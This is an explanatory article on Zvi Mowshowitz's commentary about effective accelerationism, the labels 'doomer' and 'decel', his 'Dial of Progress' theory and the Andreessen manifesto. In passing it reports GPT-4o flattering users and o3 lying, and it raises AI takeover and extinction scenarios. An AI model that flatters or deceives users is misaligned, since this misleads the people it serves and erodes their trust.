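# Zvi Mowshowitz on e/acc, the word "doomer" and the polarization of the AI debate

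## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and what quarrel was he writing about?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has covered artificial intelligence (AI) weekly since early 2023. He thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to end in catastrophe for humanity, but he wants more nuclear power, more housing and faster progress in nearly every other technology. In 2023 he reported on and took part in a quarrel, mostly on Twitter, between people who feared AI and people who wanted companies to build it as fast as possible. Many in the second group identified with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. They called Mowshowitz and others who feared AI "doomers" and, increasingly, "decels", although he agreed with them on most questions other than AI.

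Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz studied mathematics at Columbia University, traded at Jane Street Capital, ran a healthcare startup and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, well enough to enter its Hall of Fame. During the COVID-19 pandemic he sifted the news for his readers, and he later did the same for AI, as the host explains in 80,000 Hours' February 2024 interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*.

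The weekly round-up opens with the biggest news and links to his longer posts on single subjects. The rest of the week's events follow under recurring headings, such as "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" for practical uses and "They Took Our Jobs" for employment. He was still writing it in December 2026. *AI #197* (2026) has at least twenty of these headings, and he complains at the top that he is behind because too many big things are happening. The posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, where *AI #195* (2026) has an estimated reading time of 61 minutes. Everything else goes into a monthly digest. *Monthly Roundup #48* (2026) covers subjects including credit scores and the price of oat milk.

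Much of this writing links to other people's posts and gives his verdict on them. This matters for his writing on e/acc because he encountered the movement mainly on Twitter, where it was loudest.

### Afraid of AI, in favor of most other things

Mowshowitz traces his fear of AI to an old debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that an AI above a certain level of ability could quickly and repeatedly produce more ability. He said the starting goals and circumstances would determine the result, and that almost all possible results are terrible. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he found Yudkowsky "trivially, obviously, centrally right", though not in every detail or necessarily in his degree of confidence. He has given most of his charitable donations to MIRI and the Center for Applied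 Rationality, a related nonprofit.

People in this field often state their fear as a "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. Mowshowitz's latest published figure is 70%, from September 2025. The show notes to *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from that month, link higher assessments of risk to American policy on chip exports to China and to problems with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. Mowshowitz's figure is far higher than that median, though the numbers are hard to compare precisely because people differ over what counts as doom, by when, and on what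 assumptions.

His views had not softened by August 2026. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had just written that things would probably go extremely well with "even moderate prudence". According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought there would still be a large chance of a bad outcome even if people did everything basically right, unless countries cooperated on a scale with little precedent.

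Part of his reason is that making AI obedient would not be enough. The researcher David Dalrymple had cut his p(doom) from around 70% to under 5%, on the theory that better training methods make models good and that the market will push developers toward those methods. Mowshowitz doubted that the market would do this. Users had clung to GPT-4o, which flattered them, and had put up with o3's lies because it was the smartest model available. He also objected to the arithmetic. If the chance of aligning AI (getting it to do what people intend) is 95%, the chance of doom is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because many aligned superintelligences competing for resources on behalf of different owners might still leave humans with nothing.

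His policy views are less drastic than you might expect from the 70% figure. In 2024 he favored monitoring, and eventually regulating, the training of the very largest models. He had not joined Pause AI, a campaign to halt frontier development, but he was glad somebody was picketing, and he wanted governments to work out how a pause would function before they needed one. By 2026 he said he would advocate a global pause if AI research itself were automated on a large scale, or if a biological or cyber threat emerged that nobody could beat by releasing a better model first.

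He also has an argument aimed at people who love technology. He thinks that most people in 2020 would have agreed to always use AI models three months behind the best ones if this sharply reduced the risk of catastrophe, since they would get the same future three months late. Only someone who expects explosive progress, with every month mattering enormously, would lose much by it, and explosive progress is what the worried side fears. The argument depends on such a deal being available. People would be harder to persuade if the delay reduced the risk only slightly, or if only some countries observed it.

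Outside AI, he sounds like a deregulator. He founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that works on housing supply, environmental review and the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, -owned, -crewed and -flagged. He told 80,000 Hours the rules are so costly that almost no cargo moves between those ports over open ocean. A company that liquefies natural gas in Houston cannot ship it to Boston, so American gas goes to Europe while Boston buys from abroad. In December 2023, he wrote in reply to the investor Vinod Khosla that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were among the one percent of people most enthusiastic about nuclear power.

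He sees the two causes as connected. In his view, people who can afford a home and expect a decent future will think more clearly about AI than people who are frightened about money. He also uses AI constantly. A model now checks his finished posts for errors, but he says he would keep writing them himself even if a model could write them, because writing is how he thinks.

### Where e/acc came from and what it taught

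The name "e/acc" parodies effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members came to regard AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. The philosopher Nick Land had already used the word "accelerationism" for the idea that capitalism and technology form a single runaway process, and the founders of e/acc credit him with the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence.

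Beff Jezos, a pseudonym that plays on the name of Amazon's founder, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now just a buzzword. In a March 2023 conversation recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos described how the group had formed. He had a background in physics, had set up anonymous accounts and had met a few others in Twitter's live audio rooms, where they talked about the meaning of life. Then they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it.

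The philosophy itself appeared on July 10, 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published a list of points "quickly put together" from earlier conversations. It begins with physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and use that energy better. Jezos and bayeslord take life to be a product of this tendency, and they rest the claim on results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks about systems far from equilibrium. Crooks showed that a process and its exact reverse differ in probability by an exponential factor:

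P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy, roughly the disorder, that the forward process produces. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore far more likely to happen than to run backward. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. But the equation only compares a process with its own reverse, and ranking whole futures against one another takes further assumptions.

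In this argument, evolution is a special case of the same tendency, because things that copy themselves use up more energy. Intelligence is a faster version of evolution, and consciousness appears once intelligence is large and layered enough. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is how civilization as a whole finds and uses energy. The aim of e/acc is to speed all this up.

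Jezos and bayeslord base their case for markets partly on biology. According to a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies among its members. If civilization works the same way, variety lets it adapt, and regulators who suppress variety slow it down. Jezos and bayeslord also argue that planners cannot steer a chaotic system, because planners never have full information and, even with total surveillance, would have to reduce what they saw to models simple enough for a human to follow. Errors or corruption at the top of a hierarchy also spread to everything below. They conclude that when a new technology arrives, it is best to let the market find uses for it. They describe their attitude as "having faith" in this process and speak of following the "will of the universe".

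A reader who commented under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objected to that last phrase. The reader compared it to a doctor refusing to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the ecosystem. This is a version of an old philosophical point, that nature tending toward something is no reason to want it. The objection weakens the argument from physics more than the argument about markets, since someone could accept everything Jezos and bayeslord say about regulators and still not care what the universe favors.

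e/acc differed most from other technology enthusiasts in having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos, a self-described post-humanist, held that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that people should work directly on bringing this about. Jezos and bayeslord dismissed the worry that the machines might be intelligent but have no inner experience, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies". They offered no evidence for this beyond the general theory. Mowshowitz wants humans to survive and stay in charge, and in December 2026 he restated his opposition to "handoverism", his word for giving the future over to AI.

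### "Doomer" and "decel"

The word "doomer" is older than the quarrel over AI. By 2008, people who expected oil to run out and society to collapse were using it on internet forums, and some cheerfully called themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a cartoon of a young man in a dark beanie with a cigarette, who had stopped trying. Soon afterward, writers on climate change began using the word for people who thought it was too late to act.

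In the AI debate, "doomer" came to mean anyone who thinks AI may end humanity. The word still implied despair, which doesn't fit Mowshowitz well. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "in it to win it", and he wrote in *AI #196* (2026) that he was thankful at Thanksgiving that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Jezos and bayeslord were already arguing against deceleration when e/acc began, with a list of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) Studio Dirt, an online culture publication, glossed decels as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers" and listed them beside "safetycels", who put safety first. "Safetycel" takes its ending from "incel", the term for a resentful subculture of men without sexual partners, and "decel" expresses the same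 contempt.

A de-grower wants less economic growth and less technology in general, but Mowshowitz protested in December 2023 that others were using "decel" for people who were mostly in the top five percent of the population in their support for technology. He thought the word had caught on because "doomer" was no longer insulting enough.

### November 2023

The quarrel might have stayed on Twitter if not for events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back. Two of the directors who had voted him out had ties to effective altruism (EA), and many journalists and commentators described the events as a battle between EA, which favored caution, and e/acc, which favored speed. That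 account persisted even though the board's stated reason had nothing to do with speed. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay critical of both movements, notes that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to reach the general public around then.

Mowshowitz said the tone worsened sharply after that fight, which he called the Battle of the OpenAI Board. He thought accelerationists consistently misread what had happened, and that discussion on Twitter then became full of vitriol and demands to know whose side everyone was on. "It was bad before, but the last month has gotten so much worse," he wrote in early December. This was his impression as a target of the hostility, and he did not measure the change. He was also writing within days of a Forbes article that unmasked Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, while Jezos was trading insults with prospective debating partners,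 so the board fight was not the only reason tempers were high.

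## Why does he think able people argue badly about AI?

In June 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz published *The Dial of Progress* to explain why two people he admired had, in his view, made such bad arguments about AI. Its account of his opponents is kinder than his complaint about vitriol on Twitter half a year later.

One was Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He had just published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he argued that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, so it will not decide to kill us, and that companies should build it as fast as they can. The other was the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen, who was responding to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority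 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen asked why the organizers hadn't got car dealers in Republican states to sign, since they have so much political influence.

Mowshowitz thought both men were highly intelligent and meant well, but he found their arguments "bizarrely poor". He takes it as given that the arguments are bad, without rebutting them in the post, and asks why such people would make them. This resembles a habit he later criticizes, "Bulverism", which is C. S. Lewis's word for explaining how opponents came to be wrong without first showing that they are wrong. However, he offers his explanation as a guess and asks readers to tell him if it is mistaken.

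### A single dial

Mowshowitz guessed that Cowen, Andreessen and people like them think public debate can't handle nuance. In their view, a country can't decide to build more houses and power plants while holding back a few dangerous technologies. It can only choose how much freedom to allow across AI, energy, housing and everything else. More freedom lets people build, invent and trade without asking permission, but it also brings more accidents, lost jobs and upheaval. Life feels safer and more familiar when people are more restricted, but much less gets built and nobody finds out what they missed.

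On this view, anyone who talks about extinction from AI is in effect saying "Boo Progress" and turning down the whole dial, even if they meant to make a point only about AI. Mowshowitz supposes that believers in the dial would like a narrow exception for extinction risks, since people have to be alive to benefit from progress, but don't expect to get one. They expect rules that favor established companies and restrict ordinary, useful AI without addressing the real danger, along with a more negative public mood that makes it harder to build anything else.

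Someone who accepts all that should shout "Yay Progress" by whatever means work, and judge a claim by its effect on the mood rather than by whether it is true. Showing them that one of their arguments is false would then be irrelevant, and Mowshowitz thought this might be why his opponents seemed not to respond to correction. They could still quietly help to reduce the danger, and he noted that Cowen had supported private technical work on it.

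He thinks the COVID-19 pandemic went roughly this way. The best approach would have been to weigh each measure's cost against the infections it prevented, and adjust as people learned more. Instead, one camp always wanted to do more against the virus, another always wanted to get back to normal, and the two fought over how strict to be overall. But people did become more sensible about masks, surfaces, being outdoors and especially risky activities such as singing. Mowshowitz credits those who kept saying that they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb version. Without them, he argues, nobody would have had a reason to choose the sensible one.

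Mowshowitz adds a hypothetical case that is closer to AI, in which you had strong evidence of a 50% chance that COVID-19 would mutate into a threat to human survival unless the whole world suppressed it. Slightly stricter rules would barely help. You would need a bold research project and real suppression, quickly, and most people wouldn't believe you. Calling for more restrictions in general would probably make things worse. He asks what you should have done, calls it a good question, and doesn't answer it.

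He accepts much of the theory. He wrote that the single dial "somewhat exists", and that if someone gave him control of it he would turn it all the way up, even though AI would speed up with everything else. He thinks people in a prosperous society, with time to think and less reason to fight each other, would make better decisions about AI too. He admits that in some cases this would get everyone killed, or killed sooner. If there were one dial for AI and another for everything else, he would turn up the one for everything else, and he thinks people would then feel less need to rush AI. So if he has read Cowen and Andreessen correctly, he agrees with them about which way to turn a single dial but disagrees with them about whether AI has to be on it.

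In Mowshowitz's theory, the enthusiasts care so much about AI in particular because they are losing nearly everywhere else and have come to see it as their last hope. One reader of the post held roughly this view and argued that speeding up the rest of the economy takes coordination against a public that dislikes risk, while someone with the right idea can still advance software from a basement. The reader saw regulating AI as a threat to the future.

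### Arguments as soldiers

Mowshowitz rejects the rule about speech. He calls it using "arguments as soldiers", a phrase common among rationalists for backing every argument that helps your side and attacking every argument that hurts it, whether or not it is true. He understands how people with a good cause end up doing this. But he objects that any way of surviving advanced AI will depend on getting details right, and people who have stopped caring whether their statements are true won't find those details. He wants his own side to care about the truth too, whatever the other side does.

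He already had a more general vocabulary for speech that loses touch with facts. Since 2020 he has written about "simulacra levels", a four-step scale that rationalist writers adapted from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. Each level is a different reason for saying "There's a lion across the river." At level 1, you say it because it's true. At level 2, you say it because you want your listener to believe it, perhaps so that they stay on this side, whether or not it's true. At level 3, you say it to be seen as part of a group whose members say it. At level 4, you say it because you have worked out that it will benefit you, and you no longer care about the lion, or about the group except as a tool. "Yay Progress" looks like a level 3 cheer that someone has picked for level 4 reasons, but Mowshowitz doesn't make that connection himself in either *The Dial of Progress* or his long December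 2023 post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*.

### The trade offers

Mowshowitz thought that people who used nonsense arguments to block protection against extinction were "defecting", or betraying their natural allies. He also saw that they could say the same of him, since he wanted more progress but kept pushing in what they saw as the wrong direction, so he proposed some trades.

His simplest suggestion was an honest discussion of how far the one-dial theory is true, what different policies would do and what evidence would change anyone's mind. He argued that people who believe the theory had nothing to fear from this, because if the public ignores nuance, it will ignore that discussion too.

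He also suggested that worried people concentrate on AI companies and government officials, outside the mainstream, and that people like Cowen support them there in private. Alternatively, they could focus less on asking for a slowdown and more on asking for equal investment in safety. The writer Jason Crawford had made a similar plea for "solutionism". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that for every dollar spent making AI more capable, a similar amount be spent making sure it doesn't kill us. Mowshowitz noted that even Anthropic was nowhere near that ratio, but he didn't think the proposal absurd, because humans spend most of their resources on civilizing one another.

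In the offer closest to Mowshowitz's own work, the worried side would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration, science and the everyday uses of AI, and the enthusiasts would shift more of their attention to those subjects too. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk. Mowshowitz replied that Cowen could politely decline to discuss it in public, which would save everyone time. He also suggested that the two sides work out the details of regulation together, instead of one demanding intervention while the other insisted that any intervention must fail.

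It's hard to see who could have made such a deal. Mowshowitz had no authority over other people who feared AI. He was already campaigning for housing and shipping reform without getting anything in return, so Cowen and Andreessen had little to gain by agreeing. One reader added that a mass movement to shut AI down might appear whether or not the specialists wanted it, and would make such deals harder.

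Mowshowitz promoted the theory again in August on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, in the episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023). According to the episode notes, the debate is shallow because people assume you must be either for technological progress or against it. That claim is milder than the one in the June post, because people can share an assumption without choosing bad arguments on purpose.

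### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's June essay on AI dealt with particular fears about it. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) made a case for technology as a whole. The manifesto is a creed of more than 5,000 words, and many of its sentences begin "We believe". In it he calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concludes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

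Andreessen counts the people who die because AI comes late but leaves out anyone who might die because it comes early. Fortune (2023) raised the point within a day, asking about the lives AI could "just as theoretically end". He gives no argument in the manifesto that AI can't cause a catastrophe. He writes that we "will always be the masters of technology" and that all the machines work for us, but people who fear AI doubt exactly that. This belief also sets him apart from Jezos, whom he puts at the top of a list of "patron saints". Jezos expects consciousness to move into machines, while Andreessen wants at least 50 billion people and a future in the stars for our descendants.

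In a section near the end titled "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that for six decades a "demoralization campaign" has attacked technology and life under various names. He lists "existential risk" first, followed by "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth", among others. His other enemies include central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, deceleration and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it. He says these enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but by the end of the section he describes the people who hold them as captured and sick with resentment, and promises to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

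Even some readers who liked the rest objected to this. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called Andreessen an iconic thinker but said he went too far near the end. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused him of fighting a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general, and its reporter expected to be called a "decel" for saying so. Fortune's writer agreed about the straw men but thought Andreessen had a small point, because a few people, such as Signal's president Meredith Whittaker, saw no good use for generative AI.

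In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz called the position of Andreessen's manifesto "Lawful Stupid", a joke among Dungeons & Dragons players about characters who follow their code so rigidly that they do foolish things. He said the same of e/acc, which he compared to Waluigi, a video-game character who inverts the hero Luigi. Much of what Andreessen writes about nuclear power and building things is close to what Mowshowitz believes, so the insult is aimed at the refusal to make exceptions.

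By then he had also given up on getting an answer to his June proposals. "I tried to make a trade offer," he wrote, but the response was "a further declaration of ad hominem internet war" against people trying to prevent everyone's death. He still hoped for a trade, and thought a version of techno-optimism from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was a promising path. His account makes the hostility sound like a reply to his offer, but he doesn't show that Andreessen had read it, and Andreessen doesn't mention it in the manifesto. a16z has not disowned the manifesto either. In January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), in which its two founders discuss the essay and answer questions from Twitter.

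### Does the theory fit them?

The manifesto is good evidence for half of the theory. Someone who treats existential risk, sustainability and risk management as names for a single campaign seems to see only one dial. But nothing in it suggests that Andreessen privately knows better and picks weak arguments for their effect. New Savanna's *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) quotes a simpler diagnosis from the blogger Matt Yglesias, who responded to the manifesto by describing a "techno-optimist's fallacy", the belief that because technological progress has done enormous good overall, every instance of it must be good. Yglesias had trouble believing that anyone thought this, but if Andreessen does, he could have written the whole manifesto sincerely.

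Readers of *The Dial of Progress* offered simpler explanations. One thought Cowen and especially Andreessen were doing ordinary motivated reasoning, having settled on a conclusion before looking closely at the arguments. Another pointed to money, since a reputation as technology's champion helps a venture capitalist attract both startups and investors. A reader also asked how the theory could be right when Andreessen was a NIMBY, someone who opposes new building near his own home. If he wanted the dial turned up everywhere, he should have welcomed that building too. The commercial explanation fits this behavior better than Mowshowitz's does, though it is less useful for explaining Cowen, an academic economist.

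Cowen and Andreessen may also disagree with Mowshowitz about the facts. One reader called human forecasting terrible and said the best bet is always that tomorrow will look much like yesterday. If Cowen and Andreessen think something similar, warnings about extinction will sound to them like every earlier panic about a new machine, and they would dismiss those warnings without any strategic motive.

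Other readers objected to the idea of the dial itself. One suspected that it was a story clever people tell themselves to justify doing the "dumb shouty things" they accuse the masses of. During the pandemic, this reader argued, the public could have coped with being told that masks were scarce and that health workers needed them most. Officials assumed otherwise and said that masks don't work, then later that they do. Another reader noted that most people already want superweapons regulated and don't count them as "progress". On that view, the public can make exceptions, and the dispute is over whether AI becomes one.

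Believing in the dial may also help create it. One reader said that a single dial exists if enough people act as though it does, and loses its power once enough of them refuse. This supports Mowshowitz's decision to keep arguing about details. It also means that Andreessen makes it harder for anyone to ask for just one kind of caution when he lumps every kind together.

To tell strategy from sincere error, one would compare what people say in public with what they say in private. Mowshowitz offered a little such evidence about Cowen. A reader had suggested that Cowen's odd remarks were coded advice to the worried side to find better talking points. Mowshowitz thought that was too clever to work, since advice about car dealers was no use to anyone, but he added that Cowen was more direct and far more helpful in person. This fits the theory without proving it, because most people are more helpful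 in person. Another reader had tried and always failed to get intelligent one-dial thinkers to admit privately what they were doing. Andreessen gave a long interview around then, and a reader urged Mowshowitz to check his theory against it. The interviewer says in the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agrees with Andreessen, tried to get him to flesh out some of his arguments, and may not have satisfied every reader.

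Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz had described as favoring maximum progress while expecting human extinction, replied under the post. He objected to the word "extinction", asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago were extinct because they were very different from us. Mowshowitz apologized for not checking with him first and rewrote the passage. It now says that Hanson expects machines to replace biological humans, in a way that Mowshowitz himself would consider extinction. Hanson still thought it too strong to say that the machines would "mostly" not share our values. The two men disagree about whether humanity should be replaced, but they managed to debate precise wording in public. However, they did so in the comments of a specialist newsletter, and the theory is about what a mass audience can follow.

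## Does he think e/acc is a set of positions or a mood?

On the night of Friday, December 1, 2023, Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes used voice-matching software to make the identification. Verdon had not wanted his name made public, but he gave Forbes an interview "under extreme emotional duress", according to Mike Solana, who attacked the article the next day in Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023). Solana had seen emails in which Baker-White said that she and her editors considered the name a matter of public interest. Solana found this absurd for a man with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers.

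Mowshowitz condemned Forbes too, partly in rhymes that recall Dr. Seuss. He wrote that you should not dox people (reveal who is behind a pseudonym) even if they advocate policies you believe are likely to kill you and everyone you love, which was roughly his opinion of Jezos's program. He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym, and he gave Jezos credit for believing in something and standing by it. Verdon responded by confirming that he was Jezos, declaring victory and promoting his startup, which Mowshowitz thought was exactly the right move. By the end of the month Verdon was on the Lex Fridman Podcast defending the power of billionaires. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing that power to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running it.

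Mowshowitz said he had not seen anyone defend the decision to name Jezos. Solana had seen one person do so, the Forbes journalist Alex Konrad, who had contributed to the article.

The case for naming Verdon depends partly on how influential he was. Baker-White described him as leading a movement that was sweeping Silicon Valley, while Solana described a "plucky, pro-technology meme community" with an unofficial leader. Mowshowitz agreed with Solana that Forbes had behaved badly, but thought Baker-White's description of e/acc was more accurate.

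### Thirteen ways to be e/acc

Mowshowitz thought e/acc had too many positions. He wrote that it had become so loud by "combining several exclusive positions into one label", and that hatred of the supposed other side united them. He listed the positions in his December 2023 post and expanded the list a few days later. The list has thirteen entries, some of which refine others, and someone copied it into an answer to the LessWrong question *Do I count as e/acc for exclusion purposes*.

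Some of the entries are predictions. One group thinks technology always works out for the best, so superintelligence will be good for humans. Another doesn't believe AI will ever match or surpass people, and thinks companies are just building useful tools. A third thinks such AI is possible but far enough off to worry about later. A fourth expects machines smarter than us but assumes humans will stay in control of them, so all that matters is which humans are in control.

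Other people on the list fear governments and rivals more than machines. They may worry mainly about the wrong person gaining power over everyone else. They may think every alternative to building superintelligence is either impossible or a tyranny, so they would rather build it quickly and hope. Some go further and regard any attempt to slow or steer AI, sometimes even any regulation of it, as a tyranny worse than any other path. A related group expects stagnation and decline without AI, and so thinks even some chance of success justifies speed.

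One entry on Mowshowitz's list covers Jezos and others like him, who find human extinction an acceptable outcome. Another covers people who want to live forever and see AI as their chance to do so. The remaining three have little to do with AI. They are siding with whoever has power in one's own circle, being an "edge lord" (a deliberate provocateur) on Twitter and, last on the list, going by "vibes and priors" that technology is good and regulation is bad.

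These people could all vote against the same bill while expecting completely different futures. Someone who looks forward to machines replacing us and someone who thinks such machines are a fantasy can't both be right. Convincing evidence that superintelligence was five years away might lead the skeptic to change sides, but it would delight the other person.

The person who posted the question on LessWrong was a skeptic of this kind. They had heard that rationalists in Berkeley kept e/acc people out of their parties on philosophical grounds, and asked whether to stay home. They thought human-level AI was nowhere near, and compared AI safety to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Victorian times, a good institution created long before there was anything to regulate. They considered themselves "functionally e/acc", because they saw no reason to stop anyone from trying to build such AI, but "theoretically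 decel", because they would sympathize with restraint if anyone were close to succeeding. A host who knew only that they were e/acc would have misjudged most of their views.

Coalitions often mix positions like this, and people who fear AI do too. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2026 that she could not find a coherent worldview in e/acc, but she conceded that it might be no weirder than AI safety, where some people want AI stopped and others want Anthropic to take over the world as fast as possible. The list alone therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with e/acc. Mowshowitz's stronger point is that nobody can answer thirteen positions at once, and a person who defends the label can move from one to another. He believed that most people who used the label held one of the more reasonable positions, and he urged them to drop it and state their own view and reasons.

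### Waluigi

Mowshowitz explained what holds all this together by comparing e/acc to Waluigi, with effective altruism as Luigi. He had first made the comparison a week earlier, and by the time of the unmasking he thought it explained both e/acc's positions and its nastiness. If e/acc exists to be the opposite of effective altruism, its members can disagree about what AI will do as long as they know what effective altruists think, and part of the appeal is offending them.

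Mother Jones offers independent support for this, calling e/acc a "repudiation" of effective altruism. It says effective altruists give their money to charity, while accelerationists want every dollar of tech money put back into tech companies. In a comment on *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that compares views on whether the end of humanity would be bad, someone explaining e/acc to its critics likened it to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest. The commenter said an Objectivist who hears someone promoting "the benefit of all mankind" can probably assume that person is a villain, and e/acc supporters can assume the same of anyone promoting deceleration.

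But the comparison fits the followers better than the founders. The 2022 tenets' thermodynamics and faith in markets don't invert anything in effective altruism. One critic, whose remarks a reader posted under Mowshowitz's article, argued that e/acc shares some of EA's premises. Many utilitarians already hold that humans aren't special and that one should maximize some good wherever it occurs, and on this reading Jezos just says so more bluntly. The critic also repeated someone else's description of the quarrel as "transhumanist infighting", among people who all want to use technology to go beyond human limits.

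E/acc may have inverted something other than EA. A reader who replied to Grace in 2026 thought most of e/acc's supporters had started out as opponents of the political left, and had instinctively flipped the left's positions on AI when they first came across them. In a milder version of this idea, The New Atlantis notes that many of the technologists who took up e/acc didn't work on AI, and sees the movement as a counterweight to public worry about the tech industry in general. If that is right, better arguments about extinction would not have changed many minds, because people hadn't been drawn to e/acc by the question of extinction.

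### More than a meme

Solana answered critics who tried to define e/acc differently, writing that it was "not even a movement", only a funny meme in favor of technology. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting and said he was sick of it. He replied that memes don't come with multiple manifestos, or with followers who treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy, demand to know whose side people are on, or put badges of loyalty in their bios. He added that memes don't come with a persecution complex, which Roon, a well-known pseudonymous poster on AI, had noticed in e/acc.

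People added "e/acc" to their names and profiles on Twitter as a badge, and so many variants appeared that one user joked in September 2023 about testing Jezos by asking him to name ten of them. Studio Dirt quotes another user who called the tags "pronouns for tech people". That joke fits either theory, since people wear badges both because they belong to something and because they find it funny. One of Mowshowitz's readers saw little point in arguing over the word. The reader said that groups of people who share a meme certainly do everything on his list, so a meme could turn people into rude fanatics without yet having produced a movement.

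Mowshowitz thinks e/acc is a real movement even though its members have no common position. Both can be true if shared behavior and a shared enemy are enough to hold a movement together. He points out that the two main American political parties are, to some extent, Waluigis to each other, each defined by opposition to the other, and that one of them still wins each election.

The two halves of his view fit together less well when he judges individuals. He writes that anyone who calls themselves e/acc identifies with a "strawman position" on the most critical question in history, but also that most of them hold a more reasonable view. If you can infer so little about a person's beliefs from the label, using it can't commit them to the most extreme version. He can fairly say that they lend support to that version, because outsiders will count them all together.

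### The 15 percent

Mowshowitz cites one figure as evidence that most e/acc people are more moderate than Jezos. He wrote that, according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of those willing to put the label in their Twitter profile endorse the position he attributes to Jezos, that it is fine if AI leads to the death of all humans. He doesn't say how many people answered or what they were asked, and the surveys could not be traced. If they were Twitter polls, respondents chose whether to take part, and some may have picked the most outrageous option for fun.

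The wording could also change the result a great deal. A poll with two options could have put the skeptic who asked about the Berkeley parties on either side. Going through Mowshowitz's list, they stopped at the entry on extinction and said they would call it an acceptable risk, and one that humanity was running anyway. They added that the extinction of the Neanderthals had been acceptable, and that a world containing only posthumans would be too, "for some values of posthuman". They then said the whole subject was extremely academic and felt silly to take seriously.

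The 15% figure is accurate enough for Mowshowitz's argument, which works as long as people like Jezos are a minority. It is less useful to hosts deciding whom to invite. Another person who answered the question about the parties thought hosts excluded e/acc people mainly because of their attitude to human extinction. If 15% is about right, most of the people hosts turned away for that reason didn't have that attitude.

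### "Doomer", "decel" and the false choice

Mowshowitz thought the names for e/acc's opponents did more damage than "e/acc" itself. By late 2023 people on Twitter kept asking one another whether they were for acceleration or were doomers. He took the question as very strong evidence that the person asking was a full accelerationist: "Otherwise, you would ask a better question." The question leaves out people who want AI used widely in medicine and also want the government to monitor the largest training runs. Yet the choice came to seem natural, as in the summary of Bankless' podcast interview with Verdon, *Why e/acc Is Right*, which says he thinks "AI doomers" are taking humanity in the worst possible direction and then offers speeding up as the alternative to slowing down.

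He also objected that the words were inaccurate. He made this point in his reply to Vinod Khosla about nuclear power, and cited Khosla to show how rude the supposed "adults in the room" had become.

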